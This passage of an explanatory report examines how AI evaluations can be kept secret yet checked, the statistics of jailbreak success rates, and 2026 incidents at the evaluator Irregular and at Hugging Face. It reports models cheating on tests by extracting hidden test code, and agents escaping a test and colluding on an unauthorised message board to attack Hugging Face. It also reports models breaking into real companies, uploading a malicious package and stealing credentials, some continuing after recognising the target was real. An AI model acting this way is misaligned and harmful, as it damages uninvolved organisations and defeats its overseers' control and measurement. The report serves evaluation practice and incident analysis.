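| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it required a larger machine. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the figures for four ordinary cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times the GPU's. The enclave would need about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the GPU would need about eight minutes.

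Most of this cost came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. Nvidia's figure of less than 5% covers extra computing rather than the cost of a complete audit. The pilot showed that a GPU enclave can run a commercial model, but its partners published no comparable costs.

Compression also affects what the test measures. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the uncompressed one, and its summaries were worse. It gave toxic answers at about the same rate, 2.4% compared with 2.6%. The system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator concerned about rare dangerous behaviour should want a test of the version the public will use.

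Both projects also depend on the security of the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues cite some of these attacks. They suggest running a test on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. That would make the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model or the questions.

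### From fixed questions to live attacks

A fixed set of questions suits an enclave because the evaluator writes the questions beforehand, both sides approve the code once, and the results come out at the end. Red teaming suits it less well, because a red teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next. The difference matters for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned good or very good ratings on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Keeping AILuminate's ordinary prompts secret makes its score more reliable, but the score still doesn't measure resistance to attack.

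The hardware itself doesn't prevent live attacks. Attestable Audits includes a procedure in which a user sends an encrypted prompt to the model and receives a reply that nobody else can read. A red teamer could use each reply to write the next prompt. Under PySyft's rules, both sides would have to approve the chat program, but presumably not every message. An evaluator could also put an automated attacker in the enclave with the model. The prototype would be very slow for this, taking nearly three minutes to write a 300-token reply, but a GPU would solve that.

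It would be harder to get a developer to agree to private red teaming than to a fixed test. With a fixed test, the developer can limit the number of questions and the form of the results before it starts. A red teamer who could question the model in private could ask anything, including questions meant to extract information about the model itself. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this kind of theft. If the model had no safeguards, the red teamer could also obtain dangerous instructions without the developer knowing.

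Limiting how much data leaves the enclave would help. MINT Research describes a similar idea from Apollo Research, which wants to examine models while developers are still training them. Evaluators could either supply a fixed set of tests or probe the model adaptively. To protect the developer's secrets, Apollo suggests using machines the developer controls and restricting how quickly data can leave them. The data restriction is compatible with a double-blind test, but using the developer's machines would bring back the problem of trusting Google unless someone else verified the attestation.

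Preventing a developer from seeing the test conversations could also change the result of a red-team test. A developer may rely on automatic filters and on staff who review suspicious conversations and close accounts. It could put the filters in the enclave, but its staff couldn't review the conversations. The test would still show whether an attacker can beat the model and its filters, but it could exaggerate how easily an attacker would succeed against the whole system.

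After a successful attack, the developer needs enough detail to repair the flaw. An evaluator can keep a fixed set of questions secret indefinitely and report only a score, but a red team that kept its attacks secret in the same way would leave the flaw in place. The red team could instead hide its attacks during the test and give the successful ones to the developer afterwards. The developer then couldn't block particular prompts halfway through the test, and the red team could keep its unused attacks for the next model.

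Tests of AI agents would be the hardest to move into an enclave. A realistic test may need websites, email accounts or a network of computers for the agent to attack. Because an enclave protects secrets by cutting off most outside connections, the evaluator would have to build all of these inside it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make cybersecurity tests safer, because it would shut down if a model tampered with its test environment and the hashes no longer matched. The pilot didn't test this. Its hashes record software as it loads, so detecting later changes would require further checks while the agent runs.

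## Whether outsiders can check and repeat the results

An evaluator that keeps its questions or attacks secret can still let outsiders check some of its work. What they need depends on the kind of check. They might rerun the same test to see whether they get the same result, repeat the method with their own questions to see whether the finding holds more widely, or read the report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

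| What outsiders need | To rerun the same test | To repeat the method with new questions | To check the reasoning from a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The identical version, settings and safeguards | The same version, or a named later one | Its exact name, settings and safeguards |
| Questions or attacks | All of them | How the evaluator wrote, chose and checked them | Their number and subject, and an example |
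| Attempts allowed | The same number | The same number | The number, and how the evaluator combined the results |
| Tools | The same software | The same software, or a close equivalent | A description, with limits on time and computing |
| Scoring rules | The same rules and grader | The same rules | The rules, and how often the grader is wrong |
| Raw records | Useful for finding out why results differ | Useful for the same reason | Necessary for redoing the calculations |

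Outsiders can't rerun a test in the usual way if its questions are secret, but publishing the questions wouldn't make a rerun easy, because the model may change. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have updated models during outside tests, and that overloaded providers have switched to weaker versions without telling anyone.

Repeating the method with new questions lets the evaluator keep its own questions secret. It can also be a more useful check than rerunning the original questions, because a model that has memorised them would do well in a rerun but probably not on a fresh set. But if the two scores differ, nobody can be sure whether the new questions were harder or the original result was wrong.

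Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest allowance. A reader who doesn't know the allowance can't tell whether a score is close to the best the model can do.

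### Why a bare attack success rate says little

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that worked, or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. The two can be very different for the same model.

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

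1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that a single attempt works is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten and about 64% for fifty, although the model is equally weak in each case. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. The probability of that is p^k, where k is the number of attempts, so it falls as attempts are added. Over five attempts, an attack that works half the time would score 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed.

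The formula applies to a single request and can give badly wrong results when used with an average over many. Suppose 2% of single attempts succeed across 100 requests. If every request has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts at each will produce at least one success on about 64 of them. If two requests always work and the other 98 never do, fifty attempts at each will still succeed on only two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each request's chance of success as unknown. Readers need the results for each request, or at least their distribution, to know how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

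Researchers have drawn unsupported conclusions by comparing rates that count different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and picking the most promising, while the 31% came from a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The attack that scored 89% may still be better, but the comparison couldn't establish that.

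Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful questions to Llama 2, an old open model, 50 times each without any attack. They counted at least one success on 83% of the questions. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though it used a different scorer.

Some of those questions weren't harmful anyway, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. They could discover this because the earlier study had published its questions. If a commercial firm's private question set had the same fault, readers of the firm's results couldn't discover it.

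The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. One method succeeded 96% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When an AI judge assessed how specific and convincing the responses were, the same method scored 2.7% and fell from first place to last. The researchers reviewed 50 of its responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request. Nobody had established the AI judge's accuracy, so it may also have made mistakes, but counting refusal phrases was clearly a poor way to measure harm.

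Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking without changing the scorer. One attack led another by 32 percentage points. After they changed the number of attempts allowed and the way the leading attack searched for prompts, it trailed by 50 points.

A scorer that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time on both models and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the scorer correctly classified 90% of real successes on the first model but counted 30% of failures as successes, while the corresponding figures on the second model were 76% and 16%. Readers could not detect the problem if an evaluator published only the scorer's overall accuracy.

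Reports that no attack worked need similar care. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for attacks like those it sampled, not for techniques it never tried or attackers who learn from each refusal. Even a 1% rate matters if attackers can keep trying, since 300 independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

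Most of the information readers need to interpret a success rate isn't dangerous. A firm such as Gray Swan could publish the number of attempts at each request, the number that succeeded, the scoring rules and the scorer's error rates without revealing any prompts. Attackers might learn from these figures how many times to try.

Results can be hard to check even without commercial secrecy. In the research literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that success rates were often defined ambiguously and that researchers often left the calculation out of their released code. These faults often cannot be corrected later unless the evaluator kept very detailed records.

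### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of an evaluator disclosing that its own result was fragile. Its agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

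| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

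If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, Sol would have appeared roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* makes this comparison before explaining the other two estimates. By publishing all three, METR let readers see that Sol's ranking depends on a scoring decision, without having to publish any test questions.

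The same decision had a smaller effect on the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

Readers of the Sol note still have to trust METR to decide which attempts were cheating. In METR's usual procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then check them. An outsider would need the transcripts to repeat those judgements, but sharing the transcripts could reveal private tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different result even if neither made a mistake.

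### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its regular time-horizon estimates but keeps about 85% of the tasks private, so outsiders can't rerun the whole test. They can still redo the calculations and see which tasks the results depend on.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, used METR's published task information to show that an important part of the trend was based on very little data. In 2025 the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* used METR's public files to look for contamination. It could check 35 groups of tasks. Solutions were public for 11 of them, and for another ten the tasks were public but the solutions were not.

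METR later recalculated its estimates using only private tasks, to test whether public tasks were distorting them (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than about 10%, which suggests that contamination hadn't greatly inflated them. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

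In the same analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. This happened because METR fits a curve showing how success declines as tasks get longer. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve flatter, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. METR had also just fixed a separate calculation error, and the fix lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%.

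The human times are uncertain too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) disclosed that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

This openness makes the test easier to criticise and to game. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer who knows the topics could train a model to do well on them, perhaps without meaning to. The estimates are also widely republished, but this doesn't confirm them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so the same number on both sites doesn't mean that two organisations measured it.

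### Reports on chemical and biological tests

Publishing test questions about chemical and biological weapons could be dangerous, so outsiders have to rely more on the test report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and their own group included staff of METR and SecureBio.

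STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluator built and scored the test, how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models compare, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report should include an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also state what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them.

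The standard assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, but not red teaming. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent organisation and including that organisation's statement in the report. They acknowledge that even a detailed report may not let outsiders repeat every result, because the model version, software or test may be private.

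In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and recorded their reasons. The three then met to resolve disagreements, and voted on the few that remained. Before finalising their judgements, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

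Their totals are out of 23 criteria, perhaps because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading. Counting the best result for each criterion, the three reports together satisfied 16 of the 23 at least partly, including eight fully. Individual tests did much worse. The Gemini report satisfied at most five of 19 applicable criteria on any test, even counting partial credit, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 on one test but eight of 22 on another.

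None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would have falsified the report's conclusions. Secrecy might explain the missing example, although Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one with the dangerous parts redacted. Stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusions seems less likely to reveal a secret.

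A correct score can also mislead readers who lack context. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model chooses one correct answer. This suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method. Still, readers couldn't tell that the easier version might not show the improvement.

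Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, a reader would probably be more concerned about a model that matches experts than about one that is somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

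Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, so other developers' reports were probably worse. All three came out before STREAM, and newer reports may be better.

### The state of outside testing in December 2025

*Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed the state of outside assessments in December 2025, across a wider range of risks. Its evidence is less systematic than Reed and colleagues' scoring, because it relies on its contributors' experience where published sources are lacking. Many contributors work for evaluators or for AVERI, so they have some interest in finding current practice inadequate, but they are also among the few people who have seen that practice from the inside.

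The survey found that system cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and that Google DeepMind often did this. Readers of such a card can't question the evaluator, look for its own account of the test or check whether it has a conflict of interest. Other developers that want to hire the evaluator can't find it.

System cards also often didn't explain how evaluators ran their tests. Many tests relied on proprietary prompts, unusual expertise or particular settings that evaluators hadn't fully documented. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. Readers would want to know how long an evaluator had, because one that reports finding nothing serious may have run out of time.

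*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that developers and evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, but argues that these reasons don't come close to explaining all the gaps. That seems right when the missing details are the evaluator's name and how long it had for testing, since neither would usually help an attacker. Some practice has improved since the survey. For example, Google was one of the four companies METR named in its Frontier Risk Report.

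### What a trusted reviewer would have to see

Developers can reply that the public doesn't need to check results if a trusted reviewer can. This is a reasonable answer to part of the problem. Most people couldn't judge a virology test even with all the questions, and when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it found faults that few outsiders would have noticed.

A reviewer who reads only a longer version of the report still has to trust its results. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had its own test results and the model's written reasoning, but it also relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected abilities and the pressures the model had faced in training. METR could judge whether these statements were plausible, but confirming them would have required access to OpenAI's training records or staff.

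To verify a test result, a reviewer would need proof that the evaluator had tested the model the developer released, with the same safeguards. A signed record from a secure enclave could provide this. The reviewer would also need every question or attack, including any the evaluator dropped, and a complete list of runs, including those that failed or were stopped early. Otherwise the reviewer couldn't tell whether the evaluator had reported only the most convenient results. If the test ran through the developer's API, the reviewer could compare the developer's logs with the evaluator's.

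Next, the reviewer would have to score some of the responses itself. If it rescored 300 randomly chosen attempts and agreed with the evaluator on all of them, it could be about 95% confident that the evaluator had misjudged fewer than 1%. That isn't enough when successful attacks are rare, because a 1% error rate could exceed the reported success rate. In that case the reviewer should check every reported success and a large sample of the failures. It should also run some new questions or attacks of its own, since even perfect records can't show whether the original test was too easy.

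These checks would catch honest mistakes and most careless reporting, but perhaps not deliberate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud and that the level of AI audit that could rule out serious deception isn't yet feasible.

The reviewer would also need permission to publish what it checked, what it couldn't see and whether it agreed with the result. Readers would still have only one organisation's judgement. A second reviewer with the same access would make the result more credible, particularly if the two worked separately and published their disagreements. The best-qualified second reviewer for a commercial firm's secret attacks might be a rival red-teaming company, but the firm would have an obvious reason to refuse a competitor and might more readily accept a government institute.

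## How findings reach other developers and evaluators

When several developers hire the same evaluator, a fault in its tests can affect all of them, and a discovery by one client can protect the rest. Both happened in 2026 at Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real companies' systems during tests dating back to at least April. Neither Irregular nor its clients noticed until late July.

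Press accounts sometimes confuse these break-ins with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out in July after escaping from a different test. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, links Irregular to that attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came from the company's internal evaluations. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a break-in during a test at Irregular and described it as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

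### How the models reached real companies

The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that the network was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was due to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

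Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious incident, a fictional company in the test had the same name as a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack.

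In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

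OpenAI's model also attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. It exploited what seems to have been a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Google's Gemini guessed one company's password and found login details for two others in a public repository, as Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported. Google said the model had stopped in all three cases. Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service but wouldn't give more details, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026).

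Adding up the developers' figures would probably count some victims more than once. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models from several of its customers attacked the same domain. Its staff had checked that the fictional company's name didn't belong to a real company, but they missed this little-known domain.

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the shared name, since its post focuses on that one. But an evaluator trying to avoid the same mistake would need to know whether to check for one badly chosen name or check the internet connection of every test.

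### Who warned whom, and when

The dates below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts and from statements that Meta, Google and Irregular gave to the press.

| Developer | When the test ran | Who discovered the break-in | Warning between evaluator and developer | Warning to the victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earliest incident in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 27 July, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three on 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
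| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August, by OpenAI |
| Meta | No date given | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told Meta in late July | No date given | 5 August, by The Information and then Meta |
| Google | May | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told Google in late July | No date given | 18 September, by The Wall Street Journal and then Google |

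Meta's statement, reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, gives no date for Irregular's warning, so the table relies on Irregular's statement to Reuters that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

OpenAI's public disclosure of one incident helped uncover another involving an OpenAI model, through a competitor and a shared supplier. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed what its models had done to Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic started searching its own records for anything similar, and it halted all its cyber evaluations that day when it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. By 24 July, it had identified all three incidents. It told Irregular, the shared supplier, on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in by OpenAI's model on 29 July.

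This sequence is good evidence that publishing a failure helps other developers. Some of the evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April, but the company found it only after OpenAI gave it a reason to look.

The break-ins were otherwise hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures work out at about one run in 23,500. Monitoring software normally looks for signs of an attack, but a hacking test is almost entirely attacks, so the software also flags what the model is supposed to do. Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations with thousands of simulations.

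Still, discovering that the test machines were online did not require reading thousands of transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called such checks "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

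The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they had no reason to change stolen credentials until Anthropic contacted them. If Irregular or Anthropic had discovered the first break-in in April and cut the connection, Gemini probably couldn't have entered three companies in May.

### Whether client confidentiality delayed the warnings

Nobody seems to have known about the break-ins before 23 July, so confidentiality doesn't explain why they went unreported in the preceding months. Confidentiality might have made the break-ins harder to discover if each client could see only its own transcripts, but Irregular worked with all four developers and could have compared the results itself. None of the published accounts suggests that a client noticed something strange and kept quiet about it.

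After its discovery, Anthropic warned Irregular, which warned OpenAI two days later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, took longer in a similar case that same week. On 28 July it detected unusual data transfers from a hacking test it had begun three days earlier. It contained the activity within about an hour but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later.

The institute has no commercial clients, so this comparison suggests that a delay of a few days can occur without commercial secrecy. But it is only one comparison, and the institute may have its own confidentiality agreements with developers. It also had to work out which models were responsible for 19 events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another developer's models were responsible for the rest. OpenAI published an account of its own model's actions but did not name the other developer.

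Irregular's quick warning is only weak evidence that confidentiality never delays warnings. The fault was in Irregular's own test environment, so it could tell every client to check for break-ins without revealing anything about another client's model. But under the supplier terms that OpenAI published in 2025, a firm that discovered a new jailbreak in an unreleased OpenAI model would need OpenAI's written permission to tell Anthropic that the same attack might work on Claude. Irregular's contracts with its clients aren't public.

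There is better evidence that Irregular delayed its public account out of deference to clients. It wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. The post does not name them. A contract may have required this silence, or Irregular may have thought it courteous or good for business.

The post is undated, but it places the incidents in "the past few weeks", which suggests it was published in August. If so, it gave readers the false impression that every affected client had spoken, when Google had not. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosure processes.

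The Gemini model's break-ins at three companies stayed out of the news for about seven weeks after Irregular reported them to Google. Google believed they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that Google's reason was that the companies hadn't been harmed. Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins.

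Google itself decided to delay, so the delay isn't evidence that a contract prevented it from speaking. But Google could make that decision alone because Irregular stayed silent. In August an outsider could identify three affected developers and might reasonably have concluded that Google wasn't one of them. That month US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's safeguards, monitoring and containment, but she had no public reason to send Google the same letter.

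The delay probably did little further harm to the victims or to Irregular's other clients, since they had already received warnings. People outside that group were worse off. An evaluator with a similar test environment would have learned something from Gemini's use of login details in a public repository, because such use can turn a test into a real break-in even if the test's fictional companies don't share names with real ones.

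Meta's disclosure also followed a press report. The News noted that The Information had reported the break-in earlier the same day, naming the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta may have been about to announce it anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so. In its statement, Meta promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts.

### Outside investigations after an incident

The Hugging Face attack led to a more thorough public account than any of the break-ins at Irregular. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved. On 26 August it published its own technical report, which was 38 pages long according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The outside investigators published their findings the same day, subject to OpenAI's right to redact non-public information.

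Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had been attempting a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The experts who built it suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible. The models reached the same conclusion, which, according to OpenAI, apparently motivated them to cheat. The models escaped by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure.

METR's report added details that other developers could use. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An early radio account on WUWM had described the models as cheats who broke into the company that held the answers. A developer that had only that account might secure its answer keys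 but leave its scorer exposed.

No comparable outside report on Irregular appears to be public. The main sources on what went wrong are Irregular itself and clients with their own reputations to protect. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic said both sides could have prevented the incidents and approached the repairs as if it were responsible. An outside investigator with records from both sides might be able to determine how the misunderstanding arose and whether it affected one scenario or several.

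In July 2026, METR published a framework for sharing the findings of such investigations, and in September it agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. When Anthropic first described the plan in July, it said METR would have access to all the transcripts and be able to run the relevant models. With that access, METR could check Anthropic's most reassuring observation, that its latest model was the only one to stop after recognising a real target. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

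No findings from this investigation appear to be public yet. METR's November report on Anthropic was about the speed of the company's AI research, which is a different subject.

Transcripts are the hardest part to share. They could show other developers when a model had enough evidence to stop, but they may also contain a victim's passwords or reveal weaknesses in its systems. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week of its disclosure, and withheld the others for now to protect the affected organisations.

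Irregular wants developers and evaluators to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before the next incident. That seems sensible, because without one they would have to negotiate after a break-in, while victims wait and lawyers worry about liability. The agreement could require the developer to replace names and credentials but keep the order of events intact, and could set a deadline for sending the edited transcript to other evaluators.

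In September, OpenAI was planning to publish a framework for reporting cases of misaligned behaviour that arise in training, testing or use, according to Fortune (2026). The framework would be voluntary, so a developer in Google's position could still decide that an incident didn't need a public report.

### Sharing within the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can share findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four developers in the Irregular case therefore had a private way to warn one another.

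A private exchange can include details that would be dangerous in a public report, such as a working jailbreak. The recipients can test the jailbreak on their own models and fix them before criminals learn of it, without waiting for a paper or a redacted version that is safe to publish.

It is unknown whether members used the arrangement in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't mention it in their accounts, and instead describe warnings that went through Irregular. Irregular was better placed to send them because it knew which developers had used the faulty tests, while Anthropic might not have known who Irregular's other clients were.

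The Forum's members are developers, so evaluators and developers outside the Forum have to rely on a member to pass a warning on. Members also compete with one another, so a company may hesitate to describe a weakness that rivals could mention to customers. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell whether members share their most serious findings or only the ones that would do them little harm.

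### Warning developers before publication

An evaluator can also warn the affected developers directly and publish later, as Irregular does with flaws in ordinary software. If several AI models share a weakness, the evaluator would have to identify every affected developer, give each the same information, and choose a publication date that gives the slowest a reasonable time to respond.

An evaluator may need permission from the client whose model it tested before it shares an attack with other developers. The client has little reason to refuse if its own model is safe, but it might not want a rival to learn how the repair works. A contract could avoid this problem by letting the evaluator send other developers a description of the attack that doesn't identify the client or its model.

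Warnings should sometimes go to other evaluators too. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, the day before the AI Security Institute began its own test. The two tests had a similar fault. Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where Claude could search, and the institute didn't tell its agents how they could use the internet. In the institute's test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

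An immediate warning from Anthropic might have led the institute to write clearer instructions. It might have made no difference, because the institute had turned on internet access deliberately and could have thought that accidental connections did not concern it. On 24 July, Anthropic was still finding out what had happened. In its public account six days later, Anthropic advised evaluators to specify which systems a model may attack.

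Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Irregular's competitor Gray Swan, told Semafor that following every existing best practice might no longer be enough. By then, Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter. It also planned to write a white paper on safer testing. OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers, and set clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These plans could give evaluators a regular way to warn each other, so they wouldn't have to depend on press coverage.

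### Gray Swan's competition with two governments

A competition can produce findings about many developers' models at once, and the organisers can arrange in advance who will receive them. Gray Swan ran such a competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. Dziemian and colleagues described the results in 2026.

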